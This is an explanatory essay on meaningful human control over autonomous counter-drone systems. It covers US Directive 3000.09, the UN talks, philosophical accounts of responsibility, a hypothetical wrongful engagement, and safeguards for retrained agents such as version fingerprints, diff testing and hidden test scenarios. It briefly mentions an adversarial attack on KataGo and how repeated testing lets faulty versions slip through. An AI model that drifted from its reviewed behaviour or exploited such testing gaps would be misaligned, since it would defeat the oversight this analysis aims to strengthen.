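### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It does not require a human in the loop. That phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy when *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed the directive's previous version.

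People routinely confuse the directive's terms, as the website Just Security complained in July 2026. The table matches these terms to the three arrangements for human oversight. A "senior review" requires three top officials to approve the weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops use it.

| Arrangement | Directive's term | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop only | Semi-autonomous | No |
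| Human on the loop, defending a staffed base against urgent or mass attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it targets only objects |
| Human on the loop, most other uses | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects |

A veto system that guards an air base against a hundred Shaheds clearly fits the exemption for base defence, even if its drones fly from somewhere else. The exemption less clearly covers the same system against a single quadcopter that takes 70 seconds to arrive, because an operator would have time to approve the engagement. The directive's definition of supervision also requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which they cannot do if the radio delay is longer than the warning.

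Exempt systems still need a legal review, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators. They must also stay within the time and area their commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the engagement or get input from the operator. Officials must document why a system is exempt before development and again before it enters service.

It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed that review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Four years later, officials would not discuss which weapons they had reviewed (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

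On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. In the layered design described earlier, the tactics layer assigns an intruder to each drone. An official who assessed one drone on its own might call it semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the target it receives. But under the directive, an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and here software selects them. Officials can avoid this mistake by assessing the drones and the software together.

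Congress may add further duties. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

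Other orders favour speed. A September 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aims to shorten the wait for one kind of approval, the authority to operate, from months to days or weeks for counter-drone systems that have passed their tests (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). It has Task Force 401 keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. A corrected version from November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

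Delay carries a risk, since a base without defences may lose people or aircraft. But a reviewer who has to report every refusal, and never a hasty approval, has a reason to approve. Recording a "risk of action", such as the expected number of wrong engagements, next to the risk of inaction would make the comparison fairer.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A group of government experts had to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. As of March 2026, states had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

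The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote and has found it easier to act. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further consultations, but such resolutions are not binding.

Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limiting the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. Most air-defence drones would probably be limited rather than banned, because they attack objects near a known site. The general law of war still governs these weapons. Even if states had agreed on a treaty in November, it could not have been in force by December, because they would first have had to ratify it.

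### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a popular phrase in the UN talks partly because states could endorse it without agreeing on its meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it more precisely by setting two conditions, neither of which requires a person to be steering or watching.

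Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a drone belongs to the police, that is a reason to hold fire. The agents in the airport simulator cannot respond to that reason because they can neither recognise a police drone nor hold fire. A team that includes an operator can meet the tracking condition if the operator has a camera picture, knows the local flights and has time to call off the engagement.

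Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. A novice who sets waypoints for half an hour does not meet this condition. A commander might, but only after learning that the agents cannot recognise a police drone. A commander who signed an order without knowing this would be named in the record but have very little control.

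A system can meet one condition without the other. A well-designed drone might hold fire over every crowd although nobody in the unit understands why, which satisfies tracking but perhaps not tracing. A commander might also knowingly use a drone that does not take crowds into account. Tracing would then identify somebody to blame, but the system would still fail to respond to an important reason to hold fire.

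### Four properties of a controllable team

Engineers need something more specific to build and test, and *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four properties.

The system should operate only within an explicit domain that has moral as well as technical boundaries. At an airport, a technical boundary might be the wind speed above which the drones fly badly, and a moral one might be the area above the terminal. The hard limits and time windows that a commander sets in advance are much closer to such boundaries than the simulator's restricted zone, which limits where the intruder may go rather than what the defenders may do.

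People and agents should also have a compatible understanding of the situation and of each other. The airport agents cannot detect the other four defenders or whether an operator has just taken over. The operator may think that an agent is avoiding the terminal when it is only flying the shortest route. Displaying the agent's next planned action would correct some of these mistakes, and training exercises in which the agent fails would correct others.

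A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An operator whose cancel command arrives after the engagement has the authority to stop it but not the ability. An experienced technician who knows that a camera is faulty may lack the authority to act if only the commander can ground the drones. The airport can fix the operator's problem with a faster link or a longer warning, and the technician's by changing its orders.

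Finally, there should be a clear link between what an agent does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. This depends partly on keeping records. If a drone turns towards a crowd, investigators should be able to find out which policy it was running, who approved that policy and who authorised the flight. Those people should have known beforehand that they were responsible for these decisions.

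These properties are a useful checklist, but they have no thresholds. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not specify how many seconds an operator needs to have enough ability, and no single number could suit both a quadcopter and a jet-powered drone.

### Control that varies with the weapon

Legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and philosopher of robotics Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that the control required should depend on the weapon and its use. In their model, the human must prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, be accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. Strict control would be the default, but states could agree on exceptions for particular uses. Defensive systems that fire only at incoming objects are a strong candidate for an exception in which a human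 supervises the system and can veto its decisions to fire.

On this view, one air base could need approval, a veto and preset limits for different targets on the same night.

A sliding scale of human control is open to abuse, because almost any force can describe its weapons as defensive and its situation as urgent. A flat rule that a person must approve every attack would be easier to check, but few navies would accept it because it would ban Phalanx's automatic mode. The American directive already varies its requirements by use, but it lets the Pentagon judge its own cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach is better protected against abuse if states agree on the exceptions in advance, which they have struggled to do in the UN talks.

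### One wrongful engagement

Suppose a police unit with legal authority defends a civil airport in peacetime. After a week of drone sightings, the commander lets the system engage unidentified drones along the perimeter at night unless the operator cancels within 20 seconds. At 23:40, officers launch a drone to look for a missing child. They had emailed the route to the airport that afternoon, but nobody entered it. The software labels the drone hostile and a defender closes in.

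The operator is dealing with another alert and sees the warning after 10 seconds. The camera picture takes 6 seconds to load. The operator recognises the police markings in 2 seconds and cancels, but the command takes another 3 seconds to reach the defender. By then, 21 seconds have passed and the engagement has already happened. Falling wreckage injures a passer-by.

The other alert, the slow picture and the radio link used up 19 of the 20 seconds available, so the operator had one second to decide. The operator did nothing wrong unless the other alert was plainly less urgent. An operator who had spent 10 of those seconds reading a magazine instead of handling the other alert would bear some of the blame, but not for the slow picture or the missing flight plan.

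The commander's most important mistake was probably choosing a veto for a place where the police regularly fly and where slow drones usually leave time for approval. How much the commander is to blame depends on what he or she knew. Relying on the software was more reasonable if the supplier had demonstrated that it recognised police drones than if the manual warned that it did not.

The developer built a screen on which one alert could hide another, and tested the system without any civil traffic. Disclosing these weaknesses would have moved part of the responsibility to the people who used the system anyway, but the developer would bear much more of it if it had hidden them.

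The people who gave demonstrations taught the drone how to chase but had no say in whether it should engage. A volunteer who flew 30 practice episodes bears very little responsibility unless they sabotaged the training. The engineers who chose which flights to train on bear more. If they kept every fast interception and discarded the cautious ones, they made the drone reach its targets sooner, which left the operator less time.

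The buyer had asked for a system that stops 95% of attackers and set no limit on wrong engagements. The budget paid for one operator per shift. Neither decision alone caused this accident, but a second operator would have seen the warning at once, and a limit on wrong engagements would have forced the developer to test with police drones.

Any of five people could have prevented the injury, and perhaps none of them was careless enough to be guilty of a crime. Civil courts could still order the police or the airport to compensate the passer-by. In wartime, such a mistake would rarely be a war crime, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it. Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent them, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

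### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. If the machine's behaviour comes from what it learned, its makers may be unable to predict that behaviour and its operator may be unable to control it. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that it would be unfair or pointless to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine itself.

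A common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee exactly how it would turn out. Suppose a system wrongly engages 0.1% of harmless drones, and 1,000 of them pass an airport in a year. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A commander who knows the system's error rate can predict that it will probably hit a drone by mistake, though nobody can predict which one. By switching the system on, the commander chooses to accept that risk and can be asked to justify the choice. This reasoning works less well when nobody could have estimated the risk of the failure, such as when it came from a weakness that careful testers looked for and did not find.

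The law could also settle liability beforehand by making the organisation that uses the drones pay for any wrongful damage, whether or not anyone was at fault. That would compensate an injured passer-by and give the organisation a reason to improve its system. It would not satisfy people who think somebody should deserve blame when a machine kills. But some ordinary accidents also happen without anyone deserving blame, and a responsibility gap is much more worrying if organisations can create one deliberately by buying systems that nobody understands.

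### When the operator takes the blame

In practice, the person nearest to the accident may get too much blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, an operator who had little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

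The operator in the example is badly exposed to this. The operator's name is on the shift log, the cancel button was on the screen, and the official procedure allowed 20 seconds. The developer's choice of screen layout is much harder to see. A company might prefer to keep an ineffective veto, because an operator makes the product look supervised and gives investigators someone to question.

Removing the operator would remove a scapegoat, but also the person who might have saved the police drone if given a few more seconds. It is better to give operators real control or stop calling them responsible for decisions they cannot affect. The contract could state the shortest time in which trained operators reliably make a correct decision. If tests show that they need 12 seconds and a commander chooses a setting that gives them less, that commander should answer for the engagement.

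The opposite danger is that "the system failed" becomes an excuse for everyone. The adviser on the Vincennes could have checked his console, and some operators do ignore clear warnings. The American directive sensibly defines failure to include human error and poor interaction between people and machines, as well as software faults and enemy deception. Finding that an operator made a mistake therefore does not end the inquiry into the system.

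### Corrections that change a reviewed policy

A drone agent that learns from its operators' corrections keeps changing after its review, while ordinary weapons stay much the same. Suppose lawyers and testers approve version 1 in January, and engineers retrain it every week on new operator takeovers. By December the drones are running version 49, which nobody outside the engineering team has examined.

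Small updates can add up to a large change in the drone's behaviour. If every weekly update changes the agent's choice in 1% of situations, then after a year about 59% of situations (0.99⁵²) will have been unaffected. In up to 41%, the drone may act differently from the version that passed the review. Engineers who compare each version only with the one before would never find a change of more than 1%.

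The American directive requires a system that has passed a senior review to undergo another if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that they fall outside the original approval. An exempt base-defence system never had senior approval, so it stays exempt however much its policy changes, as long as its intended use still fits the exemption. Its modifications need legal review and testing, but the directive does not define how large a change counts as a modification, so weekly retraining could easily be treated as maintenance.

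Reviews should be fast enough to keep up with updates. Banning updates would leave known faults in the drones and give enemies longer to exploit them. For systems that go through senior review, the directive even requires proof that engineers can reprogram them quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

The simplest safeguard is to stop deployed agents from learning in flight. Drones on duty run a fixed version of the agent, while engineers train a copy on operators' stored corrections. The copy replaces the old version only after passing its tests, and the old version stays available in case the new one performs badly. Each version has a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if the file is altered. The drone checks the fingerprint before take-off and does not fly if the version is unapproved.

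This also guards against undisclosed changes by suppliers. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A unit's own retraining needs the same checks, because a well-meant correction can do as much damage as an unannounced update.

Much of the testing can be automated. Ruling out a wrong-engagement rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 faultless encounters. At 100 seconds each, that is 83 hours of simulated flight, which a hundred simulators running at normal speed could finish in 50 minutes. Engineers can also run the new version and the last fully reviewed one through the same recorded encounters and list every case where their outputs differ. If 40 decisions changed and 10,000 did not, a lawyer and an experienced operator could read through the 40 in an afternoon without having to read the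 rest.

The more often new versions are tested, the more likely it is that a faulty one will pass by chance. A version that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. If engineers submitted 52 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 93%. Testers should therefore record failed submissions, require longer tests after several failures, and keep some scenarios hidden from the engineers.

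The review an update needs should depend on what it changes. Retraining that only makes a drone turn more smoothly could need only the automatic tests and an engineer's signature. The lawyers and the commander should review any change to what the drone may engage, where, or with how much warning. They should also review any version that behaves differently from the last fully reviewed one in more than, say, 5% of the recorded encounters, and any version trained after a wrong engagement. The exact percentage matters less than setting it before anyone has an update they want approved.

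### What the records should hold

Investigators of the police-drone accident would need to reconstruct both the engagement and the training behind it. For the engagement, the log should show:

- the fingerprint of the agent's policy and the commander's limits in force at the time
- what each sensor reported and how the software labelled the object
- when the warning reached the operator's screen, which picture the operator opened and when each command was sent and received
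- who or what controlled the drone at every moment

Engineers need to keep the training flights and corrections behind each version, labelled with who flew them, along with the test results and the name of the person who approved that version. Codes can replace volunteers' names. If a fault turns out to come from one teacher's habit of cutting across the terminal, engineers can remove those flights and retrain.

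Most of this data takes up little space. Recording twelve four-byte numbers every second for each of five drones produces about 21 megabytes a day. Camera pictures take up far more, and at a civil airport they also record people who have nothing to do with drones. The airport could delete routine video after a few weeks and keep it longer only when there has been an alert.

Recordings matter most when they contradict people's honest memories, as they did after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. They are less useful if the unit under investigation can edit them, so a separate safety office should hold a copy. Investigators can tell from a log that a picture was open for two seconds, but not whether the operator understood it. Nor can they tell from a log of an agent's twelve inputs and its chosen turn why those inputs led to that turn, although engineers can rerun the same version of the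 network with slightly different inputs to find out what would have changed it.

### Humans as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems should see themselves as similar to dog handlers. A military dog is capable and well trained, but nobody can see into its mind, and it sometimes disobeys. Its handler is still responsible for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood thinks this analogy fits such systems better than child soldiers, who are too unpredictable and raise moral problems of their own, or centaurs, which suggest that human and machine are one.

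The argument relies on psychological research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, which separates trust in performance (whether something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A drone that stops every intruder may deserve trust in its performance but not moral trust. Wood points out that a system that strikes less reliably may be the more ethical one if it holds back to protect civilians. An airport that chose its drones by success rate alone would overlook this possibility.

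Wood also argues that trust does not depend on being able to see how a system works. People trust one another without reading minds, and dog owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would. Familiarity helps handlers sense when something is wrong. They also need technical knowledge, but it is not enough without familiarity.

The comparison with trained animals suits drones that learn from people. In Wood's example, a hunting retriever and a guide dog both know "fetch", but the retriever runs straight for the object while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. Two drones can likewise stop the same intruder in different ways because people taught them differently. The comparison also sensibly places responsibility at the decision to release the drone, when somebody usually has time to think. Wood holds that machines do not act in the moral sense, so blame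 can never pass to the drone.

The comparison with a dog handler fits less well as the number of drones grows. A handler knows one dog, while an operator may supervise five drones or fifty. The drones also all run copies of the same policy, so a dangerous habit in one is present in all of them, which is unlikely with dogs.

Software updates can also make an operator's familiarity with a drone misleading, because a new version may behave differently from the last. Teams that want to rely on familiarity should update less often and give operators practice with each new version before it goes on duty.

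Familiarity with a system is also weak protection against an enemy, because an attacker looks for conditions nobody has seen. A dog handler learns how the dog behaves in ordinary conditions. Similarly, people who had watched KataGo win thousands of games would have known its play very well but had no warning of the ring attack.

Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point to be adjusted. For air defence, the most important adjustment concerns the operator's power. Calling an operator a handler could make the crumple zone worse by attaching responsibility to someone who did not train the drone, choose it or set its limits. A dog handler who thinks the dog is unfit can refuse to take it out. Drone operators should have the same right to ground a drone or reject a new version without being punished, and a commander who overrules them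 should have to record the reason.
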